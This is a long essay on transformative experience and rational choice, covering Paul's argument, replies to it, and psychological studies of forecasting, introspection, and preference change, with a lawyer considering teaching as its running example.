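Suppose Dracula offers you one chance to become a vampire. The vampires you know all say it is wonderful. One is an old friend who used to find the idea of drinking blood disgusting. He is sure you will be happy, but says you have to become a vampire to understand why. He may have discovered something good, or the bite may have changed what he wants.

Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it and also changes what she cares about. Tasting a durian for the first time teaches her something but doesn't change what she cares about. As Crockett (2026) explains in *Transformative Experience*, descriptions of the fruit, such as that it smells like dead rats, don't tell anyone how they will like it. Having a child usually does both, and going to war or emigrating may too. Paul's list also includes becoming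 a lawyer. If Paul is right about that, the lawyer has already been through one transformation and may be judging teaching by standards she acquired at the firm.

Villiger (2024), in a survey article also called *Transformative Experience*, sets out the assumptions behind Paul's argument. Put together, they run like this:

1. To choose rationally, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total.
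2. In choices about how to live, part of an outcome's value is its subjective value, meaning the value of what it would be like for her to live it.
3. She finds out the subjective value by imagining herself in that outcome.
4. She can't accurately imagine a kind of experience she has never had.
5. The experience may also change her preferences, so she doesn't know by what standards she will later judge it.
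6. She therefore can't work out the total for any option that includes a transformative experience.

Suppose a woman gives her present life a score of 0. She scores the parts of parenthood she can foresee, such as the expense and the broken nights, at −4. If loving her own child could be worth anything from −10 to +10, parenthood as a whole comes to between −14 and +6. She could still calculate an average if she knew how likely each figure was, but Paul thinks she can't know how to value the outcomes. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), Paul concludes that choosing to have a child isn't rational if the choice rests on imagining what parenthood would be like, and neither is choosing not to.

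### Choosing a trial before knowing its worth

A follower of Mill might answer that this is why people should experiment. Paul agrees that people can try things that are minor or easy to undo, such as eating a durian. With something irreversible like parenthood, the experimenter has a way to judge the life afterwards, but when she chooses it she knows as little about its worth as anyone else.

Some experiences are also irreversible even though the action that led to them can be reversed. An emigrant can move back, but she can't undo the experience of having lived abroad. Like Ullmann-Margalit's contented father, she will judge the result by her new values.

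People can make such choices less drastic by taking them in steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how this happens in love. Smiling at someone, or having coffee or dinner with them, doesn't change a person's life, but after decades together she may have become someone she could not have imagined. Steps give her more chances to turn back, but they don't guarantee that her original self would have approved of where she ends up.

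### How much people can imagine

Many philosophers reject the fourth premise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several of their arguments. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent. Nathaniel Sharadin notes that parents lose sleep and money, and plenty of childless people know what that is like. Amy Kind thinks the difference is one of degree, so a person with a good imagination could build on the experience of babysitting to imagine being a parent.

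Nomy Arpaly blames poor imagination. Most people could work out that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, but the thought has never occurred to them. Similarly, the lawyer may picture the lessons but forget that teachers can't go to the toilet whenever they like.

Paul replies that if Harman already knew what parenthood was like, becoming a parent would not be transformative for her. The reply is consistent, but it makes the fourth premise true by definition and leaves open how many real choices the premise covers. Becoming a vampire would presumably be transformative, and so would gaining a sense one has never had. Teaching is a much weaker case, since the lawyer spent her childhood in classrooms and has trained junior colleagues.

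### Choosing on behalf of a future self

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats ignorance of one's future preferences like any other uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposes that people gather evidence on how an experience tends to change preferences, and turn it into probabilities. They then combine the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each self a weight:

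value of an option = sum of (weight of each self × value that self gives the option)

Suppose the lawyer now scores a life in teaching at 4 and a life in law at 5. She learns that about 60 per cent of people like her come to love teaching, and would score it at 8, while the other 40 per cent would score it at 3. The expected score from her future self as a teacher is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. If she stays in law, assume that she will go on scoring it at 5. To keep things simple, give her past self no weight, and let *w* be the weight of her present self:

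- Teaching: 4*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − 2*w*
- Law: 5*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5

Teaching is the better choice if her present self gets less than half the weight. Better evidence about teachers would make the 60 per cent estimate more accurate, but she would still have to decide what *w* should be. If she thinks she owes nothing to a person she has not yet become, she will stay at the firm.

Paul objects that this method treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests she has to balance, when the difficulty was how to see the future self as herself. The method also assumes that an 8 from a teacher means the same as an 8 from a lawyer. Villiger (2026) explains in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* why this is hard to establish. Utilities, the numbers that decision theorists use for value, are like temperatures: the zero and the size of a degree are arbitrary. Converting Celsius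 to Fahrenheit requires two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and no one has found two such points for comparing different people's utilities. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the scales, but whether it works is disputed.

His approach is still better than giving up, because it lets the lawyer separate her uncertainties about facts from her uncertainty about how much say to give a later self.

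### Other grounds for choosing

Perhaps she doesn't need to know what a life would be like. Someone might have a child because it fits her long-standing goals, or decide against it because she can't afford one. Staying as she is may also be bad enough to settle the matter. Rachel McKinnon argues that a trans person who is severely depressed can rationally choose to transition without knowing exactly what life afterwards will be like.

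Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. You could sensibly look, because you know the experience will be good even though you don't know what it will be like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul answers that you would be relying on values other people had assigned, and that for a choice this personal you want to assign them yourself. That may be a fair objection to choosing impersonally, but it doesn't show that the choice is irrational.

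Paul's own solution is for a woman considering children to ask instead whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become, regardless of whether she would enjoy it. She can answer that before she has a child. Paul describes this as choosing for the sake of revelation.

Villiger reports that few philosophers have accepted this solution. If the unknown feel of a life can outweigh its cost and its fit with a person's goals, it can presumably outweigh her curiosity too. Revelation also can't help someone choose between two new lives, such as teaching and medicine, because she would discover something either way. And while curiosity may be a good enough reason for the lawyer to teach for a term, it seems a poor reason to create a child, who will bear the consequences.

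### How much "what it is like" counts

Paul assumes that people care a great deal about what a new life would be like. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli tested this in 2018 by asking people how they would decide whether to have a child. Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021), in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, repeated the test with 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40. Participants rated six considerations from 0 (not at all important) to 10 (extremely important):

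| Consideration | Reuter and Messerli | Chituc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing it with one's partner | 8.66 | 9.27 |
| Financial costs | 8.26 | 8.95 |
| Fit with life goals | 7.85 | 8.70 |
| What being a parent will feel like | 7.68 | 8.01 |
| Being happy to change as a person | 6.43 | 7.51 |
| Reading about pros and cons | 5.45 | 6.96 |

What it will feel like came fourth both times, with about a sixth of the total points. Reuter and Messerli argued that people can choose rationally without knowing this as long as it carries less than half of the weight. But an average of 8 out of 10 shows that people still cared about it, and a sixth of the weight could be enough to tip a close decision.

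Chituc and colleagues think the ratings understate how much people care, because people tend to give little weight to whatever they find hard to evaluate. Someone who knows nothing about diamonds will go by size and ignore clarity, although they would care about clarity if they could judge it. So the researchers also asked participants to imagine visiting their own future for 24 hours, where they would experience life as a parent and remember it vividly afterwards. Seventy-six per cent said they would go, and most of those said they would pay. The median price was $150. Interest was highest among people who leaned towards having children but were unsure, at 96 per cent. It was 47 per cent among those who were certain they did not want children.

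The answers suggest that undecided people want this information, and many participants said so in their own words. But a day in the future would also show them their house, marriage and career, so the price they named was for more than learning how it feels to be a parent. Someone visiting her own future might also not have the values she would hold by then.

### How well people predict their feelings

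Psychologists call predicting one's future feelings affective forecasting. In a typical study, some people predict how happy they will be after an event, and the researchers compare these predictions with how happy people say they are once it has happened. People usually overestimate how much events will affect them.

If Paul is right, people should be especially bad at predicting how they will feel after transformative experiences. Mathony and Messerli tested this in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (2022) by sorting earlier studies into two groups. Four studies, with 926 participants, concerned transformative events such as serious illness, and 44, with 4,104 participants, concerned ordinary events such as football games. The average error was 0.71 standard deviations for transformative events and 0.70 for ordinary ones. If people's actual reports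 follow a bell curve, an error of that size means the average prediction is more extreme than about three-quarters of them.

Mathony and Messerli conclude that Paul's main argument fails, but they have only four studies, and their statistical test treats the participants as the sample, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The studies also measured happiness, which a person could predict correctly without having any idea what the life would be like. Even if Mathony and Messerli are right, the result should not reassure the lawyer much. It suggests that she is no worse at imagining a new life than at imagining next Saturday's match, but people are not good at imagining either.

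Part of the error may come from how researchers ask the question. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) surveyed students before and after the 2008 American presidential election, and analysed the answers of 394 who clearly preferred one candidate. Three weeks before the vote, they asked some students how happy they would feel in general if Barack Obama won, and others how happy they would feel about his win. After the election, they again asked either about happiness in general or about the result. Students accurately predicted how they would feel about the result. They overestimated only when they had predicted their general happiness and later reported it with no mention of the election.

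Most people in a follow-up study took the general question to mean how they would feel while thinking about the event. When the researchers made the question clearer in another study, the overestimates shrank but did not disappear. Other psychologists still defend the original finding. The figure of 0.7 may also be partly an artefact, because Mathony and Messerli took their studies from Levine and colleagues' own review.

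The lawyer can probably predict how she will feel when she opens her first payslip as a teacher. She is more likely to be wrong if she assumes she will feel the same way on an ordinary day, when she will mostly be thinking about something else.

### Underestimating one's own change

In forecasting studies, people usually predict their feelings, not their values. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied predictions about values in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), which covers six studies with more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In one, they asked some people how important ten basic values would be to them in ten years, and others how important the same values had been to them ten years ago. They compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds predicted with the change that 40-year-olds remembered. At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years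 younger predicted, although the gap narrowed with age.

Critics point out that the researchers did not follow the same people over time, and that the older group may have misremembered. People's predictions can also understate how much they expect to change. Suppose the lawyer is sure that her concern for status will change by two points, but thinks it equally likely to rise or fall. Her best single prediction is no change, because the two possibilities average to zero, so she would seem to have the illusion even though she expects to change. The study may therefore exaggerate the effect. If the effect is real, people planning their lives rely too heavily on their current values and would give Pettigrew's future selves too little thought.

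### Asking someone who has been there

A person can ask how somebody else found an experience instead of imagining it. Gilbert and three colleagues compared the two methods in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009). In their first experiment, 25 women students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a man. Some saw his photograph and profile. Others learned only how much a woman they did not know had enjoyed her own date with him. The women who had only the stranger's rating predicted more accurately. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would react to another student's assessment of them, gave the same result. Participants nevertheless expected information about the event itself to be the better guide.

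A stranger's rating is useful because it reflects the real date, including the pauses and bad jokes that no profile mentions. It works if people react alike, as students at one university might to the same man. The experiments were also small and concerned brief events, which left the women giving the ratings much as they were before. Becoming a vampire changes a person's tastes, so a vampire's report may be just as sincere but a poor guide for someone who is still human.

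Even honest reports can mislead a person who doesn't know which group she belongs to. In an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who go without an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't assume that her own chance is one in two. More personal data would help her find a group of people more like her, but Villiger argues that any prediction would still rest on generalizations about groups. Even a program that had read all her messages would need a rule such as "people who watch many baby videos tend to enjoy being parents." Villiger concludes that such predictions don't reveal the woman's own values about parenthood. They could still be accurate, and an accurate forecast is useful even if it doesn't explain why she would enjoy being a parent.

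### Why people resist such reports

In *Uncomfortable Decisions*, Bloom and Paul start from a joke about a behavioural economist agonising over a job offer. A friend reminds her that she studies decisions for a living and says she should list the pros and cons, weight them and add them up. "For God's sake," she shouts, "this is serious!"

Some people distrust others' reports because they consider themselves different from everyone else, and occasionally they are right. Bloom and Paul mention that one of them dislikes cheese and could have a miserable evening at a highly rated restaurant. But hardly anyone would be happier in a hotel that every other guest hated. Most people also read reviews and ask friends before deciding, so Bloom and Paul doubt that accuracy is their main worry. But the students in Gilbert's experiments misjudged which information was more accurate, so error probably explains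 some of the resistance to reports.

Bloom and Paul suggest two further reasons. One is that people want autonomy, which is making the decision themselves. The other is that they want authenticity, which in Bloom and Paul's sense requires imagining the possible lives well enough to make an informed choice between them. Someone who studies the figures and then makes up her own mind has autonomy without authenticity. Bloom thinks most people would be content with that if they trusted the data, but Paul thinks they would still feel that something was missing.

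In her example, someone is choosing whether to become a dentist or a pianist. Suppose the dentist would report a happiness of +4 and the pianist +2. Each would be glad not to have become the other, partly because training for the job had changed what they wanted. The higher score doesn't show which of them would be a natural continuation of the person choosing now and which would replace that person.

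This is a good reason not to base the decision on a happiness score alone. It is a weaker reason to rely on imagination, because by Paul's own argument the lawyer can't imagine those lives accurately. She can keep her autonomy and still use reports as evidence of what tends to happen, as long as she decides for herself how much it matters.

### What reflection, reports and trials can each settle

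Reflection is enough when the case for or against a life doesn't depend on how it feels. The lawyer doesn't have to try teaching to know that she couldn't pay her mortgage on half the salary. She can also judge much of a new life by reflection if it is made up of things she has already experienced, such as early mornings and long meetings.

Other people's reports are most useful when people tend to react alike to an experience and it leaves their values mostly unchanged. Teachers can tell someone considering the job how tiring marking is. She should ask them what last week was like rather than whether they are glad they became teachers, because those whom the job has changed will probably say they are glad. She should give most weight to teachers who resembled her before they took the job. Mill required competent judges to have known both lives, but she also needs to know what they cared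 about before they started teaching.

A lawyer considering teaching needs to try it if the answer to her question depends on her own response and people like her disagree. One such question is whether she would come to care about thirty particular children. Former lawyers can tell her that some do and some don't, and what she imagines will probably depend on her mood. A term in a school would give her better evidence, and she could still go back to the firm.

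Parenthood is harder to judge, because no one can try it first and it has changed the people who report on it. Their reports can still give a prospective parent rough odds, and she can think about how much weight to give the person she may become. If she has a child to find out what it is like, she is gambling, but Paul's argument applies equally if she stays childless because she is sure she would hate it.

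## Do these methods reveal values or change them?

If the lawyer says she cares about teaching after a term in a school, she may have learned something about herself. But perhaps the term made her care, and a term with an ambulance crew would have made her care about ambulance work instead. Deliberation raises the same doubt, since spending a weekend listing reasons for a change could make her want one.

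The difference affects how far she can rely on her answer. If a method reveals a value she already had, another good method should reveal it too. If the method changes her values, her answer depends partly on which method she happened to use. People who think values are partly made will expect some change and may welcome it, but they would still want to know whether she changed because she learned something or because of an accident, such as an easy class or a leading question.

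### Explaining why you like something

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who turned the study into a teaching demonstration, each student tasted five jams that the experts had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th. Some students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, having been told this was just to organise their thoughts, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their degree subject. An experimenter threw these pages away, and everyone rated the jams in private. The average correlation with the experts' ratings was nearly 0.6 for students who had not analysed their reasons, but under 0.2, too low to distinguish from zero, for those who had.

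Wilson and Schooler found something similar when 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion (here, ratings from students) than the choices of students who did neither. Analysing reasons seems to have drawn attention to poor criteria, and rating every feature made the courses look more alike.

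But a student who loves the jam that experts rank 45th has not made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues raised this objection themselves in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), and ran a study in which students judged their own choices. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters, of which one was a Monet, one was a Van Gogh and three were humorous. About half the women, chosen at random, wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them rated the posters. Each woman was then surprised with the offer of a poster to take home. She chose alone, from bins of rolled-up copies, so the experimenter could not see which one she took.

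Of the 21 women who had not analysed their reasons, 20 took an art poster. Of the 22 who had, 14 took an art poster and eight took a humorous one. Another experimenter phoned them an average of 25 days later (about six months later for the first eight participants) and reached 40 of the 43. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On these answers combined, the women who had analysed their reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied, although they had liked their posters as much as the others did when they chose them.

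Wilson and colleagues argue that people often don't know why they like something, so they settle on reasons that sound plausible and are easy to put into words. It is easier to say why a cat poster is funny than why a Monet is good. On average, the women gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each art poster. Their ratings followed their reasons very closely, with an average correlation of 0.93. People don't list reasons every time they look at a poster on their wall, so the women's usual taste probably returned over the next few weeks.

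The results only partly fit this explanation. It predicts regret among the women whose reasons led them to the wrong poster, and those who chose humorous posters after analysing their reasons were the least satisfied, though the researchers reached only six of them. But women who analysed their reasons and still chose an art poster were also less satisfied than those who chose one without analysing. That may be chance in a small study, or writing out reasons may spoil enjoyment in some other way. Direct replications of the jam and poster studies seem scarce, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

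If the explanation is right, the lawyer should be careful with lists of pros and cons. Salary, holidays and pension are much easier to write down than the reason an hour with a confused trainee left her in a good mood. In the poster study, the effects were also largest among women who had taken few art courses, whose reasons were less consistent with one another. So explaining her feelings is probably riskier for teaching, which she hardly knows, than for the law.

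In three more recent experiments, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023, *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*) gave people 48 moral dilemmas and asked whether an action was acceptable in each. They told some people to trust their gut reactions and others to think of reasons that would justify their answers. Across the experiments, thinking about reasons made people respond more to moral norms, such as the norm against causing harm, but had no consistent effect on how much they responded to consequences. People who thought about their intuitions instead did not show the same shift, so it did not come simply from thinking for longer.

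A norm may be easier to put into words than a balance of harms, which would fit the poster study. But people may also have cared about the norms all along and overlooked them when they answered intuitively. The experiments show that the instructions changed people's judgements, but not which judgements better reflected what people valued.

### Values people have never had to defend

In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) tested values themselves and suggested that they are truisms, meaning beliefs that are widely shared and rarely questioned. Most people think honesty matters, but few have had to argue for it. If that is right, people will have few reasons ready for their values, and those values may shift when they look for some.

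In the first of three experiments, people who analysed their reasons for particular values changed their ratings of those values. In the second, the change appeared only if the researchers had not supplied supporting reasons. In the third, the effect appeared across a range of differences between people. The researchers also checked the quality of the new ratings by testing how well they predicted people's attitudes on related subjects. The new ratings predicted these attitudes less well than the old ones did, but only among people who tend to adapt their behaviour to the company they are in.

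So for those people, analysis probably distorted the answer. For everyone else, it is harder to tell. Suppose the lawyer looks for reasons to value loyalty to her firm, finds none, and rates loyalty lower. She may have discovered that she was loyal only out of habit. Or she may just be bad at producing arguments on the spot, as many people would be if asked why cruelty is wrong. The second experiment gives some support to the latter explanation, because people's ratings depended on whether they had been given reasons. That gives some influence to whoever supplies the reasons, whether a teacher, a friend or a chatbot. But the influence need not be brief or harmful. The students in the ethics-class studies got their argument from an assigned article, and they bought less meat for weeks afterward.

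The format of a question can change what people say they value. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes a study by Norbert Schwarz in which people reported what mattered most in their lives. When they chose from a long list, 61.5 per cent picked preparing their children for life. When they had to give their own answer, only 4.6 per cent said anything similar. The list probably reminded people of something they took for granted, as one would expect if values are truisms, rather than creating all that concern for children. A person who deliberates without prompts could therefore leave out something she cares about a great deal.

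### Asking what and asking why

Other experiments suggest that reflection can improve self-knowledge. In *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit*, Hixon and Swann (1993) recruited 46 women who had scored very high or very low on a test of social self-esteem. Each received two assessments of her personality, supposedly by trainee psychologists, one flattering and one lukewarm, and rated the accuracy of each from −5 to +5. Women with low self-esteem rated the flattering one 3.1 points more accurate after ten seconds with the assessments, but only 1.1 points more accurate after 45 seconds. Given more time, they seem to have compared the assessments with what they already believed about themselves.

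In a second experiment, 45 women rated themselves on traits such as intelligence and social skills, and a friend of each woman rated her separately. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.71 when the women could concentrate, but 0.43 when they had to remember an eight-digit number while rating themselves.

A third experiment may explain why these results differ from Wilson's. Hixon and Swann asked 39 women with low self-esteem to think for 45 seconds about either what kind of person they were or why they were that kind of person. The women who thought about "what" then rated the lukewarm assessment one point more accurate than the flattering one, while those who thought about "why" rated the flattering one 2.7 points more accurate. Hixon and Swann suspect that the women in the "why" group had spent the time explaining away their faults.

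Each group had only about ten women, and they were describing themselves, not their values. Hixon and Swann also define self-insight as a clearer view of what someone already believes about herself. So a woman who underrates herself would count as insightful if she agreed with an unfavorable assessment, although the friends' ratings in the second experiment provide an outside check.

More time did not always help, either. In a final experiment, 40 men chose which of two assessors they would rather have a short chat with. They preferred the flattering one by 1.5 points after ten seconds, 0.2 after 45 seconds and 1.6 after three minutes. Hixon and Swann suggest that the men given three minutes realised it hardly mattered whether someone they would meet for 15 minutes saw them accurately. If so, these men still knew what they believed about themselves, but had decided that it didn't matter for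 this choice.

Wilson and colleagues also report that attending to a feeling without trying to explain it does not disrupt people's attitudes the way explaining it does. The lawyer could note what she feels during an hour with trainees and leave the explanation for later.

She can still look for principles, as reflective equilibrium requires. The harmful question in these experiments was about causes, such as "Why do I like this?" or "Why am I like this?" In reflective equilibrium, people mostly look for justifications, such as reasons why helping tenants would be worthwhile. She can have good grounds for thinking that tenants need lawyers without knowing what makes her enjoy explaining contracts. In practice, though, it is easy to slide from one question to the other. When she decided that donating her salary was not the useful life she had in mind, and asked herself why, she was partly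 explaining a feeling.

### Learning from how things turn out

Experience can also change people's convictions, sometimes within a single session. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave 2,328 people 13 realistic dilemmas. One was whether to quit a job in a laboratory that tests on animals, and another was whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. In each, a moral rule favoured one option, and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. After each choice, participants read what happened as a result.

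The researchers had fixed these results in advance. For a random half of participants, the cost-benefit option always turned out well and following the rule always turned out badly. For the rest, the results were reversed. The rule sometimes required people to act and sometimes to hold back, so nobody could get good results by always answering yes.

In the first experiment, with 387 people, choices moved towards whatever had worked:

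| What turned out well | Cost-benefit choices, first dilemma | Cost-benefit choices, last dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing costs and benefits | 51.8% | 68.2% |
| Following the rule | 55.7% | 44.3% |

The other three experiments found the same pattern in people's choices. People also rated how morally right an action was, but these ratings changed less, and not in every experiment.

The shift also extended to people's general moral views. Those for whom weighing costs and benefits had worked were more willing to agree that it can be right to harm some people in order to help more. In the first three experiments, the two groups differed by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations on this scale. That is a large change from 13 short stories, since psychologists usually treat answers to such questions as a stable trait.

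The evidence on donations is more mixed. In the second experiment, 380 people divided £200 between two medical charities. One promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development, and the other supports conventional research. People for whom weighing costs and benefits had worked gave the first charity £97.70 on average, against £86.73 from the others, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The third experiment had more than twice as many people and two further donation decisions, but found no reliable difference across all participants, only among those who seemed to have drawn a general lesson about rules and costs.

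In the fourth experiment, Maier and colleagues measured convictions and donations an average of about two hours later, in what looked like an unrelated study by other researchers. They had planned to test only the people who drew the general lesson, and both convictions and donations shifted in that group. The separate setting makes it unlikely that people were just trying to please the experimenters. However, people were in this subgroup because of how they had responded to the outcomes, so the comparison is less reliable than one between the two full randomized groups.

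To identify people who had drawn a general lesson, the researchers compared several mathematical models of learning. In the most successful kind, a person estimates how often each way of deciding leads to a good result and updates the estimate after every dilemma. If she starts with no opinion, a simple version is:

estimated chance of a good result = (good results so far + 1) ÷ (all results so far + 2)

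If she weighs costs and benefits four times and all four turn out well, her estimate for that method rises from 1/2 to 5/6. She then uses that estimate in the next dilemma, even if the subject is completely different. Other people seemed to learn only whether acting worked better than holding back. Between 86 and 93 per cent of people learned about the method of deciding when weighing costs and benefits worked, but only 28 to 42 per cent did when following rules worked. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because there is one way of weighing costs and benefits but many different rules, so someone who finds that honesty works learns little about whether to obey orders.

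Maier and colleagues argue that participants changed how they made decisions, not their basic ethical theory. Participants judged for themselves whether a result was good, then favoured whichever way of deciding produced results they liked. In the second experiment, their predictions about new dilemmas also changed, but their feelings about harmful-looking acts that hurt nobody, such as firing a prop gun, did not. On this reading, someone who keeps promises because broken promises usually hurt people has learned something relevant to a value she already had. Someone who thinks promises matter in themselves should not care how the stories ended. Yet the models suggest that at least 95 per cent of participants learned something from the results.

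The results participants saw were random, so the lesson they learned had no bearing on the real world. The two groups read the same dilemmas and learned opposite lessons, which shows that people who learn from results can be learning from luck. Even so, 61 per cent of participants thought the outcomes were a good reflection of whether they had decided rightly, and half said the task had given them a chance to learn to make better decisions in real life.

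In fairness to the participants, a method that worked every time outside a laboratory would be strong evidence. Maier and colleagues are optimistic about this kind of learning when feedback is frequent, prompt and accurate. Choosing a career provides almost no such feedback. The lawyer's term in a school gives her only one result, which may depend on the class she gets.

A follow-up, *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, helps to show how luck affects what people learn. People made 125 choices between following a rule and weighing costs and benefits. Each choice usually led to one situation but occasionally to another, and each situation could end well or badly. Suppose someone follows the rule and, by a rare accident, ends up in the situation that weighing costs and benefits usually leads to, and things go well. If she has a model of how the choices work, she will weigh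 costs and benefits next time, because that is the usual route to the good situation. If she simply credits whatever she did last, she will trust the rule more. Participants showed evidence of both kinds of learning, so they only partly allowed for luck.

### Liking what you have chosen

Choosing can change how much people like the options, even when they learn nothing about how the choice turned out. In studies going back to 1956, people rate some items, choose between two they like about equally, and rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower.

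Part of this pattern may be an illusion. Suppose the lawyer's true liking is 62 for teaching and 60 for law, but she is distracted and rates them 60 and 61. She chooses teaching, then rates both accurately. Teaching has gone from one point behind to two points ahead, although she likes both as much as before. The economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen showed that this kind of noise could produce the classic result even if choosing changed nothing.

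One way to check whether choosing changes preferences is to have some people rate every option twice before they choose. Their choice can't have affected either rating, so any difference between the two must be noise. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* made this comparison with holiday destinations. The difference was clearly larger when people chose after the first rating and before the second, so choosing seems to change preferences somewhat.

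Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, found that some of the change happens before people report a choice, whereas the traditional explanation is that they justify the choice to themselves afterwards. They had 178 people rate 100 snacks, choose between 50 pairs and rate the snacks again, and about two-thirds of them also gave ratings while they were choosing. The ratings of the two snacks in a pair moved apart before people reported a choice, then moved part of the way back afterwards. People chose faster, more confidently and more consistently when the gap was larger. If the same happens with careers, the lawyer may find teaching clearly better when she decides on Sunday night and only slightly better by Wednesday. That would not show that she had decided wrongly, because temporarily exaggerating the difference may be part of how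 people decide.

In a related experiment on self-justification, people who argued for a view they rejected then moved towards it. The largest attempt to repeat this result across several laboratories, discussed in *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024), did not find it. This effect is different from the one with snacks and holidays, but the failure is a reason not to assume that people always come to believe what they have said or done.

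In a study of choice blindness, Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. Most people did not notice the swap and readily explained a choice they had not made. Some even mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. In a supermarket, the same researchers secretly swapped jams and teas, and fewer than half of shoppers noticed, even when they chose cinnamon-apple jam and got grapefruit.

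The swap also affected what people chose later. When they saw the same pairs of faces again, they picked the same face as before 93 per cent of the time if the faces had not been swapped, but only 56 per cent of the time if they had been. In a published version of the face experiment, participants detected no more than a third of the swaps (Johansson et al., 2013). *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* suggests that people work out their own preferences much as they would a stranger's, by looking at past choices.

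Most people have only a slight preference between two unfamiliar faces, and nobody could swap the lawyer's career without her noticing. But a weaker version of the trick happens without an experimenter. Suppose she applied to study law because a teacher suggested it and the deadline was close, and has since spent years telling people she chose it because she loves argument. She may love argument now, but her explanation is poor evidence that she loved it at eighteen.

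### Wanting what you can have

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get, without realising it. Elster contrasted this with deliberately learning to be content. People who do that tend to think more highly of what they have, whereas the fox thinks less of what he can't have.

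In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln for decades. The men earned more and could move on to better jobs that were closed to women. Jayamma seemed to accept this as how things were. If we had asked her to record how satisfied she was, or to reflect on what she wanted from work, she might have given no sign that anything was missing. Nussbaum concludes that we can't judge a society just by whether it satisfies people's existing preferences.

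Critics reply that it is disrespectful to treat poor people's preferences as less truly their own. A woman who does not complain may know that her pay is unfair but keep quiet because she thinks she would lose her job if she protested. Adaptation can also be a kind of learning. Someone whose bad knee stops her playing football may take up chess and discover that she loves it. Her love of chess isn't a mistake just because she would never have tried it with a good knee.

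Elster suggested a way to tell the difference. Someone might prefer the country while living there, the city after moving to it, and the country again as soon as she moves back. Her preference depends on where she is living. If she had learned something from living in both places, the move back would not undo it. The lawyer could look for the same pattern. Suppose her firm refuses her a term's leave, and within a week she decides that teaching would have bored her. If the firm then changes its mind and her interest returns at once, the refusal probably caused her to lose interest.

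### Three tests

Elster's idea works only where the options change. More generally, the lawyer can ask whether a new value lasts, whether she would have reached it from a different starting point, and whether she would keep it if she knew what had caused it.

Testing for *persistence* reveals temporary effects. The women's liking for their posters seems to have faded within weeks, and the changes in people's ratings of snacks partly faded within one session. The convictions in the dilemma experiments lasted about two hours, which is too short to say much about a value. But a distortion can also last, as Jayamma's acceptance did for decades. And a value may fade for bad reasons. If the lawyer comes home from a hospital visit determined to see more of her parents but forgets within a month, she may still have been right to want that.

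*Convergence* means that people who start with opposite views end up agreeing. In the dilemma experiments, people started out evenly divided and moved apart because the researchers showed them different results. A fairer test would be to show people who disagree the same realistic mixture of results and see whether they come closer together.

Personal values need a different test, because one person may be suited to teaching and another to law. Researchers could take people who are undecided between two jobs and randomly assign which job each person tries first. If the same share of each group preferred teaching after trying both jobs, the order would not have created the preference. The lawyer can review the cases she has considered in a different order. But if she has only visited cheerful schools, she may keep reaching the same conclusion for that reason.

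*Endorsement* means that a person keeps the value after learning what produced it. Someone who learns that researchers had fixed the results of all 13 dilemmas loses her reason to trust the method that kept succeeding. A student who bought less meat because of Rachels's argument already knows what changed her mind and can check whether the argument is sound. Endorsement is more demanding than approving of a change afterwards, which even a brainwashed person might do. It isn't foolproof, because a person judges the cause by the values she now has. By the time she learns the cause, she may also have found other reasons for the value, just as people gave reasons for choosing faces they had never chosen. Those reasons may be good ones, as when someone takes up a hobby to impress another person and comes to love the hobby itself.

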